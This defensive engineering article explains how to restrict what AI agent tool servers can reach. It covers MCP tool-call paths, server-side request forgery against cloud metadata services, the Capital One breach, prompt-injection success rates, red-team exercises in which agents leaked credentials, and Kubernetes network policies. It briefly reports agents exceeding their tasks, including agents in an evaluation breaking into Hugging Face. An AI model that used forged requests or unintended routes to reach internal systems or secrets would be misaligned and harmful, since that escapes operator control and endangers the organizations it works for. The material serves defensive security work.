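# Network Segmentation for AI Agent Tool Servers: Limiting Access to Internal Systems and Secrets

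## Tool servers and the internal systems they can reach

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts and enforces rules about which parts may open connections to which others. A company might use it to keep a public website away from its payroll database. Segmentation matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking one action after another. Agents usually act through tool servers, which are programs that carry out actions for them, such as fetching a page or querying a database. A tool server often runs inside a company's own network, where it can contact systems that control other machines or hold passwords and keys. The tool may not need any of those systems to do its job, but anyone who steers the agent or takes over the server can still try to use them.

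Segmentation removes the connection between a tool server and an internal system. Three other controls address the same harm: code in the tool server can check each address before contacting it, internal systems can require every caller to authenticate, and operators can withhold credentials from the tool server. Operators can use all four together, but engineers disagree about which one to depend on when another fails. Much of the disagreement is about where a request starts and who chose its contents.

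### The path of a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that lets AI applications discover and call tool servers. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three components. The host is the AI application that a person uses; it coordinates the model and controls which connections are allowed. The host runs clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. The servers carry out the calls, either as processes on the person's computer or as remote services.

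Suppose an employee working from home asks the company's AI assistant to summarize a supplier's price page, and the company runs the assistant's page-fetching server in its cloud network. The model has a list of available tools in its context and writes a call with the tool's name and an argument, in this case the address of the price page. The host allows or blocks the call. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can invoke them on its own initiative, and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. If the host allows the call, the client sends it to the tool server as a message.

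Nothing has contacted the supplier yet. The tool server now opens a second connection, to whatever address the argument contains. It fetches the page and returns the text to the client, and the host adds that text to the model's context.

The second connection starts from the machine that runs the tool server. The request reaches the supplier's website from an address in the company's cloud network, and that network's firewall and routing rules apply. The employee's laptop at home cannot open the company's internal database console, but the tool server may well be able to. It will try if the employee's request leads the model to put the console's address in the argument.

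With a local server the two places are the same, since the request starts from the user's own computer. This is not obviously safer, because local servers can contact whatever that computer can contact, including programs that accept connections only from it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that these servers run with the same privileges as the client. A remote server poses a different problem because it typically serves many clients, according to the protocol's documentation, so all of their users' agents act from the same network position.

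MCP's isolation rules cover the connection between the host and the server. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host enforces those limits. The machine and network a server runs on determine which systems it can contact after it receives a call. An operator could therefore follow MCP's rules and still run a page fetcher where it can reach an unprotected database.

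### Two attacker positions, and an agent that needs no attacker

An attacker can enter this path at the model or at the server, and the difference matters for nearly every control.

A manipulated agent is one steered by an attacker, who thereby chooses the arguments of its tool calls but does not run code on the server. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model and makes it follow their instructions. The supplier's price page could contain such text. In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) argues that servers are designed on the assumption that arguments come from an authorized host that has vetted them, while in practice a model generates them, and anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the arguments. Syed concludes that servers must treat every argument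 as untrusted. The document is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardizes internet protocols, and has no official standing, but its conclusion follows from the path a tool call takes to the server.

What an attacker can do with a manipulated agent depends on the tool. A weather tool that accepts only a city name offers very little. A fetch tool that accepts any address lets the attacker send requests to anything the server can reach over HTTP, as many times as the host allows. The tool's options and any checks in the server's code still limit the attacker. Replies also go to the model first, so the attacker needs a further step to get stolen data out.

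A compromised server is a tool server on which an attacker, or an agent exceeding its task, can run code. A flaw in the server's software or a harmful package can allow this. *Security Best Practices*, for example, describes attackers who hide a malicious command in a client's configuration or distribute a malicious payload inside the server itself. Code running on the server is not limited to the options the tool offers. It can use any network protocol, set any part of a request, read the files and memory where the server keeps its credentials, and skip the address checks in the server's own program. Only the restrictions that the operator enforces outside the server still apply to it.

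Some tools run code by design, because agents that write software need to execute it. An attacker who manipulates an agent with access to such a tool can run code on the tool server without finding a flaw in the server.

An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker, by using a route or credential that nobody meant it to use because doing so serves its goal. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent's motive does not change what it can reach on the network. If it can only choose arguments, it has the same reach as a manipulated agent, and if it can run code, the server is compromised. But a filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions will not catch this behavior, because the text contains none.

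### What a tool server can contact

The systems a tool server can reach fall into three groups. The first is the destinations the tool needs, such as the database a query tool reads or the outside service a calendar tool calls. Most tools need only a few. A page fetcher is an exception because it may have to contact any public website, so no one can list its destinations in advance.

Another group is administrative endpoints, the internal addresses used to configure or control systems. They include cluster control interfaces, which operators use to start and stop programs across many machines, and database management consoles. Services that listen only on the local machine often belong in this group too. Their developers may have left out a password because they assumed that only programs on the same machine could connect, but a tool server running on that machine can connect without one.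 The endpoint with the worst security record is the metadata service, a local address where a cloud provider gives a machine information about itself, including temporary credentials.

The remaining group is secrets stores, which hold passwords, keys and tokens for other programs. They need separate treatment because a tool server can have a legitimate reason to contact one, such as collecting its own key at startup. But the same store usually holds the keys of many other programs, so one overly broad permission gives the server access to all of them.

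A tool server may be able to contact an internal system without being authorized to use it. It can contact a database console if the network delivers its connection there, but it is authorized only if the console accepts its request. A server that gets no further than the login page has made contact without being authorized. A server with a stolen password still can't use the console if it has no route to it. Serious damage usually requires both contact and authorization, which is why one camp in the dispute concentrates on removing contact and another on tightening authorization.

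An attacker can benefit from reaching a system even without logging in. Contact shows that the system exists and often which software it runs, and it lets the attacker try to exploit flaws that don't require a login. *Security Best Practices* notes that when an MCP client is tricked into contacting internal addresses while looking up login information, even error messages can reveal how the internal network is laid out.

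In other cases, contact alone is enough for access because the system accepts anyone who can connect, as a local service without a password does. Kubernetes, a common system for running clusters, comes close to this. *Cloud Instance Metadata Endpoints*, a set of personal security notes by ldamoredev, describes how Kubernetes by default places a token for the cluster's control interface in a file that any program in the same unit can read. Code on a compromised server in that unit therefore has contact and at least some authorization. A manipulated agent has only contact if it uses a simple fetch tool that can neither read the file nor attach the token to a request.

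### Forged requests and the metadata service

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to a destination that its operator did not intend. The flaw is much older than AI agents, and any web application that fetches an address supplied by a visitor, such as to import a picture or preview a link, can have it. A tool server that fetches pages can have the same flaw, because it fetches addresses supplied by a model. Users have reported such flaws in MCP servers on public issue trackers, and Syed lists some of them. The forged request comes from inside the network, so an outward-facing firewall does not detect it as an intrusion. Some internal services change something when they receive a request, so a forged request can do more than read data.

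The metadata service, which gives credentials to any software that can reach it, is the classic target. It addressed an earlier security problem. A program on a rented cloud machine needs to prove to the provider's storage service that it may read certain files. Developers used to write a permanent key into the program or copy it onto the machine, where it could leak and would keep working afterwards. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let customers attach a role, which is a named set of permissions, to the machine instead. Software on the machine asks the metadata service, at a fixed local address, for credentials and receives temporary ones for that role, which AWS replaces frequently. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the address is "link-local", meaning that only software on the machine can contact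 it.

The original version authorized any request that came from the machine, on the assumption that the machine's legitimate software had sent it. SSRF defeats this check without breaking any network rule, because the request does come from the machine, and someone outside chooses only the address it goes to.

### Capital One

In March 2019, an intruder used this path to copy the data of about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank that kept its systems on AWS. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* calls it arguably the first high-profile breach to use the technique.

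The bank ran a web application firewall, a program that filters requests on their way to a website. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, reports that a misconfiguration let the intruder trick this firewall into relaying requests to the metadata service. The service returned credentials for the firewall's role, which had permission to list and read the bank's stored files, something a firewall would hardly need. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, draws on court records and published analyses to report that the credentials opened more than 700 storage folders and that the intruder copied nearly 30 gigabytes from them. The bank had encrypted some of the data, but by its own account the unauthorized access also made decryption possible. Capital One learned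 of the breach four months later, when an outsider emailed a tip.

The intruder, a former AWS engineer, had built a scanner to find other customers with similar mistakes. In June 2022, a jury convicted the engineer of wire fraud and computer intrusions involving more than 30 organizations. Capital One paid an $80 million fine and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

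Amazon and its critics disagreed about the cause. In an August 2019 letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief security officer, wrote that the company believed the intruder had used SSRF but that it "was not the primary factor". Schmidt blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions "likely broader than intended", and added that an attacker who got that far had several other ways to reach the data. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden replied that Google had built mandatory protections against SSRF into its cloud in 2013 and Microsoft had done so in 2017. They argued that Amazon shared the responsibility because it had known of the weakness and sold the service anyway.

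Both sides identified something that contributed to the theft. Schmidt was right that the permissions determined how bad it was, because credentials for a role that could read no customer files would have been of little use. But the firewall obtained those credentials from a local address that required no authentication, and Schmidt's letter does not show that the alternatives would have been as easy.

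The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021) alleges that the intruder copied the files to a server at home. Once the credentials had been stolen, blocking connections from the firewall's machine to the bank's storage would not have stopped the intruder, who no longer needed that machine. It would have been better to block the earlier connection between the firewall's filtering software and the metadata service.

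### What the second version changed

AWS released a second version of the metadata service in November 2019, while maintaining that the first was "fully secure". The main change is that software must first send a PUT request for a session token, a secret string that lasts up to six hours, and then include that token in each request for information or credentials.

This stops many forged requests because an attacker exploiting SSRF often controls only the address. Most vulnerable programs send GET requests, which fetch a page, and cannot add a token to them. AWS reported that the vast majority of the misconfigured firewalls it had analyzed would not pass on a PUT request, and that the two steps together protect against the vast majority of real SSRF flaws, but it published no counts. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request carries a header that proxies usually add to record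 the original caller. Google's simpler protection requires every request to include a fixed header. AWS argued that its design is stronger because many SSRF flaws let an attacker set headers, and a fixed header is not secret.

The other change limits how far the token can travel. Each device that forwards a network packet subtracts one from a counter in the packet and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. AWS set this counter to 1 by default on the reply that contains the token. Software on the machine still receives the reply normally, but if the machine is misconfigured to forward traffic for outsiders, it discards the reply instead of sending it on.

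The benefit for a tool server depends on which parts of a request the tool lets the model set. A manipulated agent cannot obtain a token through a fetch tool that sends only GET requests with fixed headers. A general-purpose HTTP tool that lets the model set the request type and headers removes most of that protection, because the agent can then make both requests as legitimate software would.

Code on a compromised server faces even fewer obstacles. AWS designed the exchange so that any software on the machine can get a token without a preset password, and the service cannot distinguish an attacker's program from the operator's. The limit on distance sometimes helps by accident. A container, an isolated package in which a program runs, can have its own small network inside the machine, and the extra step then uses up the counter. But operators can raise the limit, and it does not stop code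 that runs directly on the machine. The restriction on where a session token works also does not apply to the role credentials obtained with it.

Many machines also still accept the older version 1 requests. AWS left both versions on by default in 2019, and Datadog Security Labs found that customers were slow to switch. AWS did not announce until 2023 that new types of machine would use only version 2 unless a customer turned version 1 back on (InfoQ, 2023). AWS still cautions that machines created before mid-2024 may allow version 1.

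A tool server that needs no cloud credentials doesn't need either version of the instance metadata service. AWS lets customers turn the service off, and its 2019 announcement also mentions an older measure, a local firewall rule that stops chosen software from contacting the service's address. The rule works no matter how well a request imitates a legitimate one.

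## The case for limiting what a tool server can contact

Network separation extends the idea behind AWS's local firewall rule to every internal system that a tool server does not need. The operator lists the few connections the tool requires and blocks all others, a policy called default deny.

*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's account of what worked and what failed in its agent products, divides an agent's risk into the chance of a bad action and the damage the action can do. Training a model to resist prompt injection, filtering what it reads, and asking a person to approve its actions all lower the chance. Limiting what a tool server can contact limits the damage. Anthropic reports that the chance of failure has fallen steadily, while the possible damage has grown because developers now routinely give agents access that they would have refused a year earlier.

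The expected damage from misuse of a tool server in a year is at most the probability that an attacker or an overreaching agent misuses it, multiplied by the worst damage possible through the systems it can contact. Better training lowers the probability, but the probability also depends on attackers, who can try again or invent new methods. The worst possible damage depends on the network's rules, and the operator can at least list the systems involved before anything goes wrong. If the network has no route to a system, the server can't contact it, whether the attempt results from an injected instruction, a flaw in the server's software or an agent looking for a shortcut.

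Anthropic describes the safeguards around the model as probabilistic, because they "shape only what the agent tends to do". Network rules can also fail if an operator writes the wrong rule or a firewall has a bug, but more persuasive text does not make either failure more likely. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of a large body of research, that agents become safer when developers build boundaries into the system instead of leaving them to prompt instructions. The survey organizes existing findings and does not measure how much safer agents become, so the case for network limits depends on how often the probabilistic safeguards fail.

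### How often the other safeguards fail

Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The rate after 100 attempts is at least fifty times the single-attempt rate. It is lower than the 9.5% or so expected if attempts succeeded independently, presumably because some scenarios resist almost every attempt.

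Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives newer rates from a different Gray Swan benchmark: 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. The attacks came from earlier public competitions and did not adapt to the model, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.7. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Switching models can therefore considerably change the odds of a successful attack, even if the network stays the same.

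Models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reported that, without added safeguards, attacks through a graphical interface against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In Anthropic's September test of graphical computer use, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find new weaknesses because the company's latest models already scored near the maximum on commonly used tests.

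The September system card also contains the best reason to doubt that p will soon be too small to matter, which would otherwise be a reasonable conclusion. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model. Against Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced that only to 36.

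Anthropic considers this test highly permissive. The attacker practiced on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and they risk detection with each attempt, so the 91% does not estimate the risk to ordinary users. It does show how much a model's measured resistance depends on the attacker, which matters because an operator has to decide what a tool server can access before knowing who will attack it.

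In that test, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocked about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic diverted these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the diverted requests, and none through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging about Fable 5.1, but an operator who chose it for its resistance to attacks would often have got that of Opus 4.8 instead.

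Filters did best in Anthropic's browser test. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten of 110 test environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. However, the testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not adapted to the newer model or its filters. Agents can also exceed their task without any attacker, and Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of these overeager actions before they take effect.

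People may also approve an agent's requests without checking them carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network, and users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure does not show how many harmful ones people approved. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to people paying less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic later let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox that blocked network access by default, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Enforced limits can therefore make human approval more useful by leaving people with fewer decisions to make.

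### A request from the user

In February 2026, during an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code. The request looked like ordinary collaboration, and the prompt resembled routine setup instructions but included one to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. The credentials left the machine in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

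The 24 out of 25 result comes from one prompt on one company's agent, so it is not a general failure rate. The exercise matters because the filters had little to detect. They check for text that conflicts with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Greater resistance to prompt injection does not solve this problem either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But in tests without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

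In the February exercise, the agent could read the credentials file and connect to an outside address that its work did not require. Anthropic's remedies were file restrictions and limits on egress (outgoing connections). Either remedy alone would have stopped this theft, so the exercise is good evidence for enforced limits in general but somewhat weaker evidence for network limits in particular.

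### Access limits written into prompts

Two 2026 studies tested telling the model which destinations or tools are off limits, which an operator might do instead of restricting network access.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket website with an AI assistant and tried to use prompt injection to cause SSRF. The assistant's only tool sent a GET request to whatever address the model supplied. An administrative interface on the same machine accepted only local connections, so the tool could reach it. In four of the five attack scenarios, the attacker directly asked the assistant to contact an internal address to find running services, read user records or change data. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when an ordinary user asked about the event. The researchers tested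 seven models in April 2026, with ten trials for each scenario.

Llama 3.3 carried out all four direct attacks in every trial, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. Results for the models in between were mixed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, refused to look for running services but changed data through the administrative interface in all ten trials in which the interface confirmed the change.

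Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then added an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, to the model's instructions and told it to refuse everything else. This stopped the direct attacks on all seven models. The planted review failed on six of the models but worked on Llama 3.3 in all ten trials, up from six of ten before the change. The researchers suggest that the written allowlist made the attack more effective, but they had also rewritten the review to get around the allowlist, which may explain the increase.

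These attacks were simple, and the attacker supplied the exact internal address. The ten trials also ran in one conversation, so they were not independent. Still, the experiment shows how a manipulated agent can reach an administrative endpoint, and how much the outcome can vary between models with the same server and network.

The researchers recommended network limits but did not test them. They regard checks in the application's code as the most important protection and network rules as an additional one, but note that default deny could still block an attack after someone has taken control of the model. In their setup, a firewall between machines would not have stopped the requests, because they never left the machine. To stop them, the operator would have had to move the tool elsewhere or restrict connections within the machine.

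Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested tool access and not network access. Three models each received 200 tasks and a list of 71 to 182 tools, some of which the agent had no authorization to use. The tasks pushed the models toward the forbidden tools, for example through a user who claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent refund. Uppala compared three conditions:

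| Model | No limits | Limits written into the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model selected a forbidden tool. The zeros follow from the design, because a model cannot select a tool that isn't on its list, and a proxy also checked every call in case the model named one anyway.

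The middle column probably overstates the problem for some models. Uppala required the models to call a tool in every task, so they could not refuse. A separate test allowed them to decline, using 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the limits in the prompt, Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The models are also small or old by late 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in the later Haiku 5.5, but Uppala's tasks mostly applied pressure openly rather than through hidden commands.

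The lesson applies to networks by close analogy. In both cases the operator can ask the model not to use something or can make it unavailable, and only making it unavailable works the same way for every model. Uppala also acknowledges that removing a tool from one agent does not help if that agent can delegate the job to another with broader permissions, and networks have an equivalent gap.

### Counting what a server can reach

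One way to find such gaps is to draw the network as a directed graph, with a point for each system and an arrow from u to v if the network lets u open a connection to v. Direction matters because a ticket server may open connections to its database while the database can only reply.

The reachable set of a tool server s, written R(s), contains every other system reachable by following arrows from s. Some of these systems are direct contacts, one arrow away. Others are reached through a transitive path, which is a route to a forbidden system that passes through a permitted one.

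R(s) is a worst case because an attacker can continue beyond an intermediate system only if that system forwards requests or the attacker can take control of it. A proxy forwards requests by design, while a database usually does not.

Consider a company with three tool servers: one fetches web pages, one looks up support tickets and one issues refunds. They share a flat network, in which every system can contact every other, with six internal systems. These are a ticket database, a payments interface, a metadata service, a cluster control interface, a secrets store and a build console, which controls how the company's software is assembled. (In a real cloud each machine has its own local route to the metadata service, but a single point is enough here.)

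Each of the three tool servers can contact the other two and the six internal systems, which makes eight connections per server and 24 in all. If a web page manipulates the agent that uses the fetch server, the attacker can try all eight of that server's connections, even though fetching public pages requires none of them.

The operator now separates the network and allows only three connections. The ticket server can contact its database, and the refund server can contact the payments interface. The fetch server can contact only an egress proxy, which receives all its outgoing requests and can refuse them. The proxy is new, so the tools needed only two of the original 24 connections.

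If the proxy, the database and the payments interface cannot open connections to other internal systems, each tool server's reachable set has shrunk from eight systems to one. But suppose the operator puts the proxy on the old flat network, where it can contact all six internal systems:

| Tool server | Flat network | Separated, proxy has no internal routes | Separated, proxy can contact six internal systems |
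|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Tickets | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Refunds | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The fetch server still has only one direct connection, so someone who checked only the tool servers' rules would find nothing wrong. But a manipulated agent could ask the server to fetch an internal address, and the proxy could deliver the request. The Capital One intruder used a similar path through the bank's web application firewall.

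A single internal route can be almost as bad. Suppose the proxy can contact only the cluster control interface, which can contact the other five internal systems and the two remaining tool servers. The fetch server's reachable set then contains nine systems, one more than on the flat network, because it now includes the proxy. This path is harder to use than a direct connection, because the attacker would need authorization at the control interface, or a flaw in it, to get any further. The operator can close the path by denying the proxy any route to internal systems, in addition to configuring the proxy to refuse requests for them.

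The other permitted systems need the same check. For example, if the payments interface collects its own key from the secrets store, the refund server could reach the store through that interface. The operator may have good reason to keep the connection, but then has to protect the payments interface as a route to the store.

### Harm through the connections that remain

Network segmentation does not prevent harm through the connections a tool needs. A manipulated agent can still request false refunds through the refund server, and the payments interface will receive them from a permitted sender. The ticket server can still read or delete whatever its database account allows. Narrower permissions help limit this harm, and Anthropic notes that developers can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to live systems.

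Segmentation therefore helps some servers more than others. It helps the fetch server most, because that server can do its whole job without contacting any of the company's six internal systems. It helps the refund server less, because the most obvious danger there is fraud, which would happen through the one connection the server needs. Segmentation still stops an attacker who takes over the refund server from moving directly to the build console or the cluster control interface.

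Data can also leave through a permitted destination, as Anthropic learned when files escaped through a domain that its own allowlist had to include.

A boundary around the agent does not necessarily contain its tool servers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs the code the agent writes inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network limits. Anthropic originally ran local MCP servers there too, but later moved them out, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs. The virtual machine still restricts the agent's code, but operators have to write separate rules to limit what those servers can contact.

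## How the network separation is built and tested

The company can separate its three tool servers with features that most clouds and Kubernetes clusters already include. Combining them takes care, because each can filter connections by only some of their properties, and an operator can easily write rules that block nothing.

### The order of construction

The operator starts by listing the destinations each tool needs, with the protocol and port. The three example servers need one each: the ticket database, the payments interface and the egress proxy. On real servers, libraries may also contact update or statistics services that nobody listed. Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* suggests starting a server with no network access and reading its denied requests in the proxy's log. (Stacklok makes ToolHive, a program that runs MCP servers in containers.) A less disruptive method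 is to log forbidden requests without blocking them, which *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, describes as an option for its agents' sandboxes. Log-only mode provides no protection, so it belongs in a test environment. With either method, the operator still has to decide whether the tool needs each logged destination, because an attacker's destination would appear in the log too.

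Each server then gets its own network segment. If all three servers shared a segment, an attacker who took over the fetch server could still try to call the refund server. In Kubernetes, this separation can mean giving each server and the egress proxy its own namespace, a named division of the cluster. A namespace contains pods, each made up of one or more containers that share a network address.

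Kubernetes lets every pod contact every other pod by default, even across namespaces, which can expose administrative endpoints. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications and found 634 network misconfigurations. In Concourse, a system for building software, any pod in the cluster could connect to the channels that control the worker machines, although only the local machine should have had access. The researchers could use these channels to start their own containers and edit running jobs. Binding the channels to the local address or adding a rule to limit which pods could connect would have prevented this.

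The operator next blocks all outbound connections, then allows the ones on the list. If the operator forgets a connection the tool needs, the tool breaks and someone reports it. Had the operator started from open access and removed dangerous connections one at a time, a forgotten one would have stayed open, and nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

The servers also need protection from callers. In Microsoft's *Section 3*, part of a workshop on securing MCP servers, a gateway checks logins, limits the rate of requests and filters content before passing calls on. But the servers behind it have public addresses that follow a predictable pattern, so anyone who finds an address can call that server directly and skip every check. For production, Microsoft recommends putting the gateway and the servers in a private network where the servers have no public address. A rule that admits only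 the gateway's address also works if that address doesn't change. The gateway can instead add a secret header to each call, but this requires new code in the server, which still has to read unauthorized requests before refusing them.

Outbound rules do not restrict incoming calls. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon runs for training coding agents. The service creates sandboxes, isolated environments in which a model's commands run. Each sandbox is in effect a tool server that runs code by design. Earlier versions blocked outbound traffic from some sandboxes but did not authenticate incoming calls, and in a live check an unrelated pod ran commands in sandboxes whose outbound rules were working. Amazon then required a secret token for each sandbox and added a rule that admits only the training job's pods and the local machine. If the refund server left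 incoming calls equally open, any program in the cluster could request refunds.

The last step moves administration to a separate network. The cluster control interface and the consoles accept connections only from the administration network, and the tool servers have no route to that network. AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon EC2* suggests separate firewall groups or network interfaces for management traffic. Administrators can still connect to a tool server to repair it. AWS firewall groups allow replies to an incoming connection without an outbound rule, so the server never needs permission to open a connection to the administration network.

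### What each layer can decide

An operator can enforce these steps in several places, and each place offers different information about a connection.

| Layer | Decides by | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Destination network | Different services on the same network |
| Cloud firewall group | Address, protocol and port | On AWS, the metadata service and Amazon's name server |
| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | Pod, namespace, address range and port | Domain names, and traffic to the pod's own machine |
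| Name-based policy | Addresses returned for approved names | Different sites that share an address |
| Controlled name server | Name being looked up | Connections made straight to a numeric address |
| Egress proxy | Host name, and sometimes path and request type | Traffic that never passes through it |

Anthropic recommends running agents in a private subnet with no internet gateway and using cloud firewall rules to block all egress except to a proxy. However, AWS says its firewall groups do not filter requests to the metadata service or to Amazon's name server, so a tool server in a group that allows no outbound traffic could still request its machine's credentials from the metadata service. A group attached to a machine also applies equally to every pod on it, but AWS lets operators assign groups to individual pods instead.

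Inside a cluster, the standard tool is NetworkPolicy, which selects certain pods and lists the connections they may make or accept. Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, for version 1.36, states that a pod's inbound or outbound connections are unrestricted until a policy for that direction selects the pod. After that, only listed connections work in that direction. The sender's outbound rules and the receiver's inbound rules must both allow a connection. The payments interface can therefore have its own policy that admits only the refund server, and that restriction would still hold if someone later made the fetch server's outbound policy too broad.

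Policies are additive, so a pod selected by two policies may make any connection that either one allows. The core interface has no explicit deny rules, so a strict policy cannot cancel a loose one. Finding out what the fetch server can contact requires checking every policy that selects it, not just the one named after it.

Enforcement depends on the cluster's network plugin, the software that connects pods to each other. Kubernetes accepts and stores a policy even if the plugin doesn't support policies, and the policy then has no effect. Even when the plugin enforces policies, a pod can always exchange traffic with its own node, the machine it runs on. The tool server can therefore reach any service listening on that machine, so the operator should keep sensitive services off it or protect them with the machine's own firewall. The tool server also should not run in a pod that uses the node's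 network directly, because most plugins cannot distinguish such a pod's traffic from the node's and ignore the pod when applying policies.

The following policy covers the fetch server. Port numbers and most of the names are examples.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: web-fetch
  namespace: web-fetch             # this server's own segment
spec:
  podSelector: {}                  # applies to every pod in the namespace
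  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]   # blocks whatever is not listed below
  ingress:
  - from:                          # only the gateway may call the server
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: mcp-gateway
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  egress:
  - to:                            # the only way out is the proxy
    - namespaceSelector:
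        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 3128}
  - to:                            # lets the server look up the proxy's name
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:                 # no hyphen: both conditions must hold
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
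    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

It is easy to add a hyphen before the last `podSelector` by mistake. The two conditions would then become alternatives, and the fetch server could contact every pod in the system namespace on port 53. The proxy also needs its own policy, which allows public addresses but excludes the company's internal ranges, so that the fetch server cannot reach internal systems through it.

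Because policies only add permissions, a team that controls a namespace can allow traffic that the security team meant to block. Newer cluster-wide policies address this. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities* says that clusters in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service evaluate administrators' rules first and that namespace owners cannot override them. These rules can also explicitly deny traffic. Kubernetes' *Admin Network Policy (ANP)* lists blocking access to metadata servers and internal cloud interfaces as a typical use.

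Neither the core NetworkPolicy interface nor an ordinary firewall group accepts a domain name such as "api.example.com" in its rules, which is inconvenient when a tool calls an outside service whose IP addresses keep changing. Name-based policies do accept domain names, usually by watching the answers to a pod's DNS lookups and opening the addresses that belong to approved names. Kubernetes' *NPEP-133*, a proposal for a standard version, permits names only in allow rules, because the plugin may not know every address behind a name. A missing address causes an allow rule to block a legitimate connection, but it would cause a deny rule to let forbidden traffic through. The proposal also requires plugins that watch lookups to trust only the cluster's own DNS server, since a forged answer could otherwise open an address the attacker chose.

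Support for name-based rules varies by cloud provider. Amazon's service supports them only in Auto Mode, and Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* states that a policy can only use names that resolve to at most 50 addresses. The three example servers don't need these rules because two contact internal systems that Kubernetes can select by label, and the third sends all its traffic to the proxy.

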